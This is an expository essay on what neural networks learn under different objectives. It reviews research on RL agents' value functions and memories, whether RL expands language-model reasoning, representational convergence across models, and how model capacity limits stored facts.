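A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. A value function that merely associated diamonds with reward would give a higher estimate whenever a diamond was in view, even without the pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 situations from just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each: with both the diamond and the pickaxe, with only the diamond, with only the pickaxe, and with neither. The version with both had the highest estimate in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The figure for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, was 87.7%. The value function also rated a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3% of cases, and in 82% of cases it valued nearby water most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

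The agent has no memory to record which tasks it has completed, so its value function relies on a shortcut and treats a full inventory as a sign that few rewards are left. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories between an early and a late moment of the same episode, and the late inventory lowered the estimate at both moments in 89.1% of 10,000 episodes. This shortcut usually works, but it can produce mistakes. For example, when stone is in view, the value function typically gives a lower estimate if the agent has the wooden pickaxe it needs to mine the stone.

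Everything the researchers tested affects reward, and their method detects only knowledge that changes the estimate of future reward. The agent might also have known a great deal about features of the game that earn no reward.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, tested whether agents also learn information that is less useful for their task. They trained blind agents, which could sense only their own movement, to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. They succeeded 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited, but almost always failed without memory.

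The researchers then trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory at the end of its journey. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area covered by either. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for agents that had random parameters and followed the same routes, so some information survives in an agent's memory even when the agent is untrained.

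Wijmans and colleagues also gave the memory to a new agent making the same journey, and it took shortcuts and skipped detours. The new agent scored 85% for success and efficiency, compared with 63% for the original agent, which had first explored the house. The researchers also tried to decode where the original agent had been earlier, and made larger errors for positions on detours that had looped back on themselves. The agent had largely forgotten these positions, which contributed little to reaching the goal. This is direct evidence that the objective selects what an agent remembers, although knowing where a dead end lies can still be of some use.

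The environment had a large effect even though the objective stayed the same. An agent trained in only one house memorized that house's shortest paths and failed completely in new houses. Agents with a depth camera showed no convincing evidence of a floor plan in memory, despite having more information. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that the camera let them succeed with a simpler strategy. The reward for reaching the goal therefore required a map only when combined with blindness and unfamiliar houses.

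The third study concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in its network. They took many of the concepts from the code that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions, and wrote another 116 themselves. The probes recovered many concepts, including whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately from the network's internal activity than from the raw board. Most of this knowledge appeared quite suddenly, from around 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, and a second run gave similar results.

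The probes failed to recover some concepts, many of which concerned pawns. For example, they did poorly at counting the pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. AlphaZero may have had no use for the count, but McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes could use only a limited number of neurons, which makes information spread over many pawns hard to find. They compared their results with probes of the raw board and with probes for random numbers. Neither comparison shows whether the network encodes real features of a position that don't affect who wins, such as whether the number of pieces on dark squares is odd.

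AlphaZero's network also learned more than human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not occur in human games. It describes extracting new concepts from the network, which four top grandmasters then studied. Reward can therefore lead an agent to knowledge that no human text contains, at least in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice.

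### Whether reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models that have already learned from trillions of tokens. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Scores rise, sometimes by a lot, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned something new or become better at using what it already had.

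Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, while a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

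The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version within 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised one-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

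Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average accuracy rises from 10% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

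Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' results, so the researchers checked the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 such problems, the original model had produced valid reasoning at least once for 24. The trained model's solutions were also of a kind that the original model was already likely to write. But a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, k, so the test can detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

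How reinforcement learning works helps explain this. In their comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues had the model attempt each problem eight times. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight earns a reward, but if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is below 1%. When all eight fail, the most common algorithm has no better attempt to favour, so the model learns nothing from the problem. The algorithm therefore mostly strengthens solutions the model already finds quite often.

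The same explanation suggests a way past the limit. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard problem from one in 1,000 to one in ten, and the model could then learn from the hard problem directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a sequence can take a model beyond what it could do before. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks than usual, and reported gains of 54.8% on logic puzzles, 25.1% in science and 14.7% in mathematics.

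Large gains don't settle whether training adds new abilities, because better use of existing ones would also produce them. Yue and colleagues' own models improved substantially while solving a narrower range of problems. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can shrink the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current methods and left open whether much more training would change the result. Researchers were still debating the question in mid-2026.

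### Facts are easier to settle than reasoning

The evidence about plain facts is clearer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on questions about one set of facts and tested it on another. The test facts were common in ordinary text, but the model initially could not produce them when asked. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on them from 0% to 10.1%. Training directly on the correct answers to the same questions raised it to only 0.96%, and training on the model's own correct answers raised it to 2.4%.

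The practice questions did not contain the test facts, so the model must have learned those facts earlier. Practice improved its ability to recall them. The researchers attribute most of the gain to repeatedly generating new answers and learning from the results. The model still failed on about nine in ten of the test facts.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that reinforcement learning mainly takes facts to which the model had given a low probability and makes them its most likely answers. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that a model can encode a right answer it never gives.

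That result also exposes a weakness in the argument over reasoning. If a model can know a fact without stating it in 1,000 attempts, pass@k can underestimate what it knows. When a model solves a problem after reinforcement learning that it had never solved before despite many attempts, it might have learned something new, or it might have become better at using what it already knew. To tell these apart, researchers would need to look inside the original model, or train it on unrelated problems and test it again.

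### How much a reward can teach

A reward contains so little information that many people expect reinforcement learning to add little. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only 0.47 bits if the model passes 10% of the time, even though the attempt may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) therefore treats the success of reinforcement learning as a puzzle.

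A million pass-or-fail episodes supply at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. For comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses rough figures for GPT-4's size and training data to estimate that the model has about 3 bits of storage for each of the roughly 10 trillion tokens it learned from. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* starts from the similar observation that a model is much larger than the data used in its later training. In its mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well when it adjusted only a tiny add-on to the network as when it adjusted every parameter.

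The limit is severe for arbitrary facts. A document that states the four-digit code for a harbour gate gives a model all 13 bits at once. An agent that has to guess the code, and learns only whether the gate opened, needs about 5,000 attempts on average, or about 5 billion if the code has ten digits.

But the limit doesn't apply to things a model can work out from what it already knows. The rules of chess fit on a page, and every good move follows from them. AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of computation to find good moves, but hardly any outside information. Its training also gave it far more than one number per game, because its network learned to match the results of a search through possible moves at each position. A mathematical proof also adds no facts about the world to the axioms, though it can be very hard to find. A model can therefore get much better at reasoning from few bits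 of reward, but there is good reason to doubt that it could learn many new names, dates or drug doses this way.

The count also leaves out what the agent observes. A model that runs programs or searches the web receives error messages and documents as well as a final score. Standard methods don't train it to predict the messages or documents, but these can affect which of its actions succeed and so what it learns to do next time. Developers can also reward the agent at each step instead of only at the end, which raises the limit further.

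### What is stored and what can be retrieved

The objective most affects what a model stores when the model has not already stored it for some other reason. The blind agents knew nothing about a house except what they gathered on the way to the goal, and they remembered little of most detours. Rathi and Radford's language models read medical words but were not trained to predict them, and they learned much less medicine than ordinary models did. In both cases the network received the information, but the objective did little or nothing to reinforce storing it.

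Once a model has learned from a broad collection of text, a later objective mainly changes which facts the model can retrieve and which methods it tries first. The clearest sign is that practice on some facts helps the model retrieve others, as in the experiment where the result rose from 0% to 10.1%.

In their experiments on the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues trained models on some facts in both orders, but the models still could not reverse facts they had seen in only one. If the reversed facts had been stored and were merely hard to retrieve, this practice should probably have helped. It seems that next-token prediction stored each association in one direction and that the other direction had to be learned separately for each fact. Kitouni and colleagues got models to learn both directions by hiding random tokens during training.

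If the operator first trains both harbour agents to predict the port's full records, both have an incentive to learn about cranes and fish. Later rewards for containers or for fish would probably change what each agent uses far more than what it knows, unless that training went on long enough to overwrite the knowledge it doesn't use. If the operator trains them on reward from the start, the container agent has no incentive to learn about fish. It might still learn something about them by accident, but the studies of Crafter, navigation and chess reveal little about how much.

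## Whether networks trained for different purposes represent the world alike

Probes detect only the features researchers think to look for, so they could miss much of what the container agent and the fishing agent have in common. Researchers can also compare two networks as wholes, by giving both the same inputs and measuring whether the networks arrange those inputs in the same way. They don't need to know what any part of the arrangement means.

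### Comparing two networks

A network turns an image into a list of numbers, the activity of its units, which we can treat as a position in space. We can't directly compare positions in two networks, because the networks may have different numbers of units, and the tenth unit in one doesn't correspond to the tenth unit in the other. But we can compare which images are close together in each network.

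Nearest-neighbour overlap starts by listing the k images closest to each image in each network. The score is the average share of these lists on which the two networks agree. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of images instead. For each network, it takes a table K of how similar the network makes each pair, measured from the average position of all the images, and then compares the two tables:

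CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

Here ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and near 0 if the tables are unrelated.

Suppose three networks each reduce four photographs to a single number. The table compares each network with network A, using one neighbour per photograph. (With one number per photograph, CKA is just the square of the ordinary correlation.)

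| | Freighter | Ferry | Cod | Herring | Neighbour overlap with A | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 | | |
| Network B | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 100% | 0.45 |
| Network C | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 50% | 0.99 |

Network B pairs the ships and the fish as A does but reverses the order within each pair, which lowers CKA without changing any photograph's nearest neighbour. Network C places every photograph almost exactly where A does, but the ferry is slightly closer to the cod than to the freighter. C is therefore more similar to A by CKA, although only B keeps all of A's nearest neighbours.

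### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are both shadows of the same world.

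Huh and colleagues' main evidence is the overlap in nearest neighbours between vision models and language models. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across the two kinds of model. The overlap was larger for language models that predicted text better. CKA gave much less support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes Huh and colleagues' own remark that the CKA trend was very weak, even between models of the same type.

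Huh and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Many representations are good enough to tell ships from fish, but far fewer also let a network estimate their size and predict where they will go next. Value equivalence is the formal counterpart, since each independent value function rules out more models. On this explanation, networks become alike because their objectives are broad, so it is no reason to expect two networks with one narrow task each to be alike.

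Another suggested cause is capacity. Small networks with different designs may each learn only an approximation of the best representation, and their approximations may differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent it fully, and so to reach the same solution.

Finally, training favours simple solutions, so networks should tend towards the simplest representation that fits their data. That representation would depend mostly on the environment, because the structure of the data largely determines which fit is simplest. But different networks would converge only if the same representations were simple for all of them, which depends on their design.

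### Whether similarity carries over to other images

Two networks that represent photographs of flowers similarly might represent satellite images quite differently. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 vision models and 23 sets of images in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. The models had three kinds of objective. Classifiers learned to predict human labels, image-text models learned to match pictures with captions, and self-supervised models learned from pictures alone, for example by filling in hidden parts.

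The researchers calculated CKA for every pair of models on each set of images. They then correlated these scores between image sets to check whether the pairs of models most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The average correlation over all pairs of image sets was 0.756.

Similarities among self-supervised models carried over best from one image set to another. Similarities involving classifiers carried over worst, especially those between classifiers and image-text models. The models' objective made more difference than their size, and architecture made little difference.

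This result concerns whether the similarity between models is consistent across sets of images, which is different from whether the models converge. Suppose three pairs of models have similarity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on flowers and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on satellite images. The correlation is 1, although no pair is very similar on flowers. Conversely, all the models could be very similar on both sets, while the small differences between pairs' scores on one set don't predict those on the other. The self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, but the image-text models were the most alike.

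The high similarity among image-text models suggests that the objective also affects convergence, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the data, because only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets and every model trained on one of the large labelled collections was a classifier. Ciernik and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters little for consistency, but this applies only to large and varied datasets, since less varied data had a noticeable effect.

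They also found that the link between accuracy and similar representations depends on the dataset. On sets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations. On ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday objects, many pairs of models did well with different representations. This may be because a broad set of photographs allows several ways to recognise an object, including from its background. If so, more varied images do not narrow the range of solutions in the way Huh and colleagues expect more varied tasks to.

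### Correcting for chance

Even unrelated networks get scores above zero. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, two random neighbour lists share about 1% of their entries on average (10/1,023). The chance level for CKA is often much higher, and it rises with the networks' effective dimension. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's activity varies. With the same 1,024 items, two networks that each have an effective dimension of 200 get a CKA of about 0.2 by chance.

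Larger models usually have more dimensions, which can raise their raw CKA scores even if their representations don't become more alike. They also usually have more layers, which can raise the reported score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models give 100 comparisons, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768, and the highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

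Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the pictures so that they no longer match the captions. They repeat the whole analysis on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the score τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

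where s is the original score. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1, and a pair of large models scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.17, so the large models are no longer the more similar pair.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Other measures that use the whole arrangement of inputs also lost their trends, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

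The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the threshold for the best pair of layers depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that matched best. If that threshold rises faster with model size than the score does, the correction can reverse the trend. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families of models.

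| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept the same direction after the correction in all four families. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are weak evidence either way because each covers only three model sizes. Whether the whole arrangement converges therefore remains an open question.

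The neighbour trend can also reverse depending on how activity values are processed. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing networks. In one test on the middle layers of BLOOMZ, using the usual scaling without clipping changed the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

### Neighbours, order and distances

The similarity that remains between vision and language models is small in absolute terms. For the median pair of models, Shi and colleagues found that 9.1% of the ten nearest neighbours matched in a set of 256 images, but only 0.85% in a set of 16,384. Koepke and colleagues' earlier paper, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), reported a similar drop on larger sets and concluded that the shared structure is coarse.

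But the larger set also makes the test harder. Ten neighbours are 4% of 256 images but only 0.06% of 16,384, and these are the overlaps expected by chance. The measured overlap falls from roughly 8%, about twice the chance level, to under 1%, about 14 times the chance level. A vision model and a language model might both place a ferry near other ships but differ in which ten of several hundred ships they place closest to it.

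*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that agree on which items are neighbours also agree on the distances between them. The test still counted shared neighbours but gave less credit where the distances differed. The average score fell to 39% of its original value when a 10% difference in distance removed about 60% of the credit, and to 6% when a 1% difference removed that much. Scores also rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter.

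The agreement extends beyond neighbours to the whole arrangement, according to You and colleagues. They link all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, and find that larger models agree more on which items are linked. However, this network always links every item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of those the models share, so the test mostly repeats the neighbour comparison.

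Different objectives could explain why networks agree on neighbours but not on distances. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised model with two contrastive objectives, which both train a network to recognise which inputs belong together. With enough data, the two learners agree on the order of all the distances, but a squared distance D in one becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

in the other, where t is a setting of the first objective. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the largest is now about twice the smallest instead of four times. The learners would have identical nearest neighbours and a CKA below 1.

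The proof shows that objectives can change distances while preserving their order, but existing models don't seem to differ mainly in this way. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives, all 64 pairs differed even in which images were neighbours. Between pretrained vision and language models, a curved relation like the one in the proof explained almost none of the difference that a straight-line relation left unexplained.

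Networks can also represent the world differently when their objective and environment are the same. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct data. With ordinary training from random starting points, none of 500 pairs agreed closely on which inputs were neighbours or how far apart inputs were, even with unlimited data. A penalty on large parameters made them agree reliably. Without the penalty, one network might record the tide on a scale of 0 to 10 and the wind on a scale of 0 to 1, while another swapped the two scales. The second half of each network would undo the scaling, and both would produce the same output from the same information, so a difference in distances is not good evidence that two networks have learned different things.

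Bangachev and colleagues propose that a network's representations depend on both its environment and its objective. They treat a representation as a weighted sum of attributes, such as "ship" or "on water". In their model, the object alone determines which attributes it has, while the weights depend on the network's data, objective and architecture. Objects that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every strong network, though the distances between them vary with the weights. As evidence, they extracted attribute-like features from trained networks and found that these often matched better between images and text than the full representations did.

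On this account, both harbour agents would represent a trawler under a crane as having the attributes "crane" and "fish", with different weights. But an assumption of the model is that every attribute an object has gets a substantial weight. This may be reasonable for networks that learn from broad collections of pictures or text, but it excludes the possibility that matters most here, that the container agent gives "fish" no weight at all.

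How closely networks agree about a thing also depends on how much data they have about it. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models that summarise text as vectors, and found more agreement about common words than rare ones. The pattern fits noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

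### Predictors of what happens next

The networks above process pictures or text and don't act. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict the next state of a simulated environment after an action. The five environments included mazes, objects to push and a rope. Each predictor received its observations through one of several fixed vision networks, such as DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet, and learned to predict that network's next output.

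Neighbour overlap with the DINOv2 predictor rose during training for the SigLIP and MAE predictors in most environments. At the first stage of training, the overlap was usually lower than it was for the raw vision features, so the predictors weren't simply passing on the similarity of their inputs. The ResNet predictor stayed different throughout, which could be because ResNet has a different type of architecture from the others or because its predictor was worse at most of the planning tasks.

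They also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, training only small adapters to connect them. In a maze, a combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP reached the goal 90% of the time, compared with 100% for each original predictor. In a harder task it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals. Combinations that used the first half of the MAE predictor almost always failed the harder task, though the whole MAE predictor succeeded more than half the time.

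These results show that predictors can reach similar and partly interchangeable representations from different visual inputs. Each comparison used the same environment and the same kind of prediction, so the results can't establish whether the environment or the objective is responsible. The shared environment could explain the similarity just as well as the objective, which Li, Ma and colleagues describe as a pressure towards a shared structure.

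### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth gives a more general reason to expect similar representations in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), where he proposes that the environment largely determines which concepts are useful. Most details of a system have no effect on anything far away, and the information that does matter at a distance fits into a short summary. On this hypothesis, human concepts are mostly such summaries, and a wide variety of other minds would learn them too.

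Wentworth's standard example is a gas. Its molecules collide so often that a tiny error in an estimate of their positions soon makes their later positions unpredictable. Only a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, predictably affect anything outside the container. An agent predicting what the gas will do to a distant piston therefore needs little other information about the gas, whatever it wants the piston for.

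The tide in the harbour is a similar case. Neither agent can follow every movement of the water, but the height of the tide affects the ships' decks, the fish and everything else along the shore. If the hypothesis is right, both agents would learn the concept of a tide because the environment leaves them few alternatives.

The main objection is that a fact can have distant effects without being useful to a particular agent. The difference between a jammed crane and one waiting for a lorry is visible from across the quay, but the agent in the earlier crane example could ignore it. An agent may also need a detail that has almost no distant effects, such as the code for a gate. What counts as "far away" already depends partly on what the agent wants to predict or change.

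The hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about which concepts are available. The environment makes "tide" a much better concept than the position of one drop of water for almost any agent that needs either. But an agent won't necessarily learn every good concept. The container agent could have no concept of a shoal, even if the fishing agent has an excellent one.

The hypothesis predicts agreement between vision and language models, but such agreement is weak support because people produced the data. A model could learn to separate ferries from freighters because this is a natural division in the world, or because the people who labelled and captioned the pictures kept making that distinction.

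### From similar representations to shared knowledge

A similarity score compares how two networks respond to a chosen set of inputs, not the facts they have stored. Two networks could give every photograph in a collection the same nearest neighbours, placing the north crane beside the other cranes, even if only one had learned that the north crane jams in frost. That fact might affect a single answer without noticeably changing where the network places the photograph relative to others. How models store facts of this kind depends heavily on their size, so it needs separate evidence.

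Even two networks that respond identically to the same photographs may represent different things. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state in an animal's brain occurs when it sees either a dog or a horse in poor light, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents a dog or "a dog or a badly lit horse". Suppose that, in the harbour photographs, low water always comes with exposed mud. Two networks could group these photographs identically, one by the water level and the other by the colour of the mud, and their similarity score would be the same as if both had used the water level.

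Landau and Keren argue that we also need to know what the rest of the network does with a state, and how this contributes to success at a task. Finding this out requires interventions like those described earlier. Joining two predictors partly tests this, because the second half of one has to work with the output of the first half of the other. But the adapter between them is also trained, so it could account for some of the success.

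Similarity between models that learn from overlapping data is also weak evidence about what independent learners would find. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, the source of the pictures and captions in the main test. Image-text models learn from captions, so their similarity to language models isn't surprising. The best evidence comes from vision models trained only on pictures, because they share no text with a language model. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and they may have chosen similar subjects for both.

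The objectives in these studies are also more alike than a reward for containers and a reward for fish. Predicting text, matching captions and filling in hidden parts of a picture can differ greatly in form, but they all encourage a network to represent almost anything in its data. Similarities between these networks are therefore little evidence about agents that can ignore most of what they see.

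A more direct test would be to train the three agents from the original example from scratch and compare how they represent the same images. Ciernik and colleagues found that similarity depends on the images used. Photographs of stacked containers would probably make the two container agents appear more alike, and photographs of the water would do the same for the two agents in the harbour. The test would therefore need both, along with photographs from beyond the breakwater, where only the fishing agent has been.

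## How capacity and compute decide which facts are learned

Two agents with access to the same library can have no knowledge in common if each can store only a small part of it. Suppose one agent designs drugs and the other writes advertisements. Each can learn any of five subjects, which take up equal space but are worth different amounts to the two agents.

| | Chemistry | Mathematics | Programming | Psychology | Football |
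|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the drug designer | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Worth to the advertiser | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |

If each agent fills its space with the subjects worth most to it, the number they share depends on how much space they have.

| Room for | Drug designer learns | Advertiser learns | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two subjects | chemistry, mathematics | psychology, programming | 0 |
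| Three | the same, plus programming | the same, plus mathematics | 2 |
| Four | the same, plus psychology | the same, plus football | 3 |
| Unlimited | nothing more | the same, plus chemistry | 4 |

With unlimited room they differ only over football, which is worth nothing to the designer.

The example assumes that the subjects are separate. If nobody could learn programming without mathematics, an advertiser with room for two subjects would do best to learn psychology and mathematics, and would share mathematics with the designer. The example also assumes that a subject's value is fixed, but a first course in programming is usually more useful than a tenth course. Agents that could learn a little of every subject would probably have more knowledge in common.

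It also assumes that learning uses nothing except space. Suppose the time and computation needed to learn each subject subtracted 1.5 from its value. The advertiser would then skip chemistry even with unlimited space, and the two agents would never share more than three subjects.

More room doesn't always increase the overlap. Suppose we add a sixth subject, reading, which is worth 10 to both agents. With room for one subject, both learn reading, so their knowledge is identical. With room for three, they still share only reading, and with room for four they share three subjects. Very small and very large agents can therefore share a larger fraction of what they know than medium-sized agents do.

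### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of imaginary people to measure how much a language model can store. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so a model couldn't infer one from another. These choices amount to about 47 bits per person. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, mostly in varied wordings, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

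After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and designs, compared with about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about nearly four million of these people, counting a few bits for each name. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

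Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used text with no meaning at all. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained

64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits

A model that has learned nothing about a sequence needs 704 bits to encode it, while a model that has memorised it needs almost none, so the reduction in bits measures how much the model has stored. The researchers trained models on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total amount stored stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. The average over models of different sizes was about 3.5 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models memorised.

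*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter, for very small networks that had to memorise random labels.

The figures differ partly because the experiments count different things. Every bit of a random sequence counts, and the sequence always appears in the same form. With the biographies, only the facts count, although the model also has to connect them to names in many different sentences. The amount of training also differs, since Morris and colleagues' model would have processed each of 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for each biographical fact. The 0.78 is the most that those networks stored at the dataset sizes tested, not an upper limit.

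Even at the higher figures, a model's capacity is small compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about one bit for every 500 tokens. A model has to store the general patterns of language only once, and much of a text follows from them, but it can't store most of the particulars.

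Limited capacity can also change the kind of thing a model learns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised small datasets passage by passage and began to predict new text better only once the dataset contained more information than they could store. One explanation is that a model that can't store each passage has to find what the passages have in common. In the harbour, an agent that can't store the height of every ship's deck at every hour has a reason to learn the tide, and so does any other agent whose records depend on the tide.

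### Having room for a fact is not enough

A model can have plenty of room for a set of facts and learn almost none of them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of artificial biographies and ordinary web pages. One set of 320,000 biographies would take up about 15 million bits if each contained as much information as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters has room for about 140 million.

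When biographies made up a quarter of the training text or less, the 70-million-parameter models recalled almost nothing about the people in them. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share passed 30%. Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. For a 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

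Increasing model size had a similarly abrupt effect. With the share held fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the biographies, while slightly larger ones recalled most. This threshold size was higher when the share was smaller.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which someone packing a bag of limited size chooses the items worth most for the space they take up. The web pages compete with the biographies for the same storage. If a fact appears with frequency f in the training text, using one bit of storage on it lowers the average loss by f bits. Web text offers a bigger improvement at first, because the most general patterns of language come up constantly, but each further bit helps less. If the best possible loss on web text with M bits of storage is C + A/M^α, where A, C and α are constants, the next bit lowers it by about

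αA / M^(α+1)

The fact is worth storing once f exceeds this threshold. This form of the threshold assumes that the facts make up only a small share of the text. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore be proportional to 1/M^(α+1), so it falls faster than the model grows.

To test this, the researchers trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies, and measured the exponent α + 1 at about 1.15. Their estimate from the loss on web text was fairly close, at about 1.28. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

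The transition is sharp because all the biographies in a set are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same point. Real facts vary in frequency, so larger models should learn them more gradually, common ones first. Gu and colleagues tested this by asking three families of open-weight models factual questions, using visits to Wikipedia pages as a rough measure of how often a fact appears in text. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller models could, though the trend differed between families.

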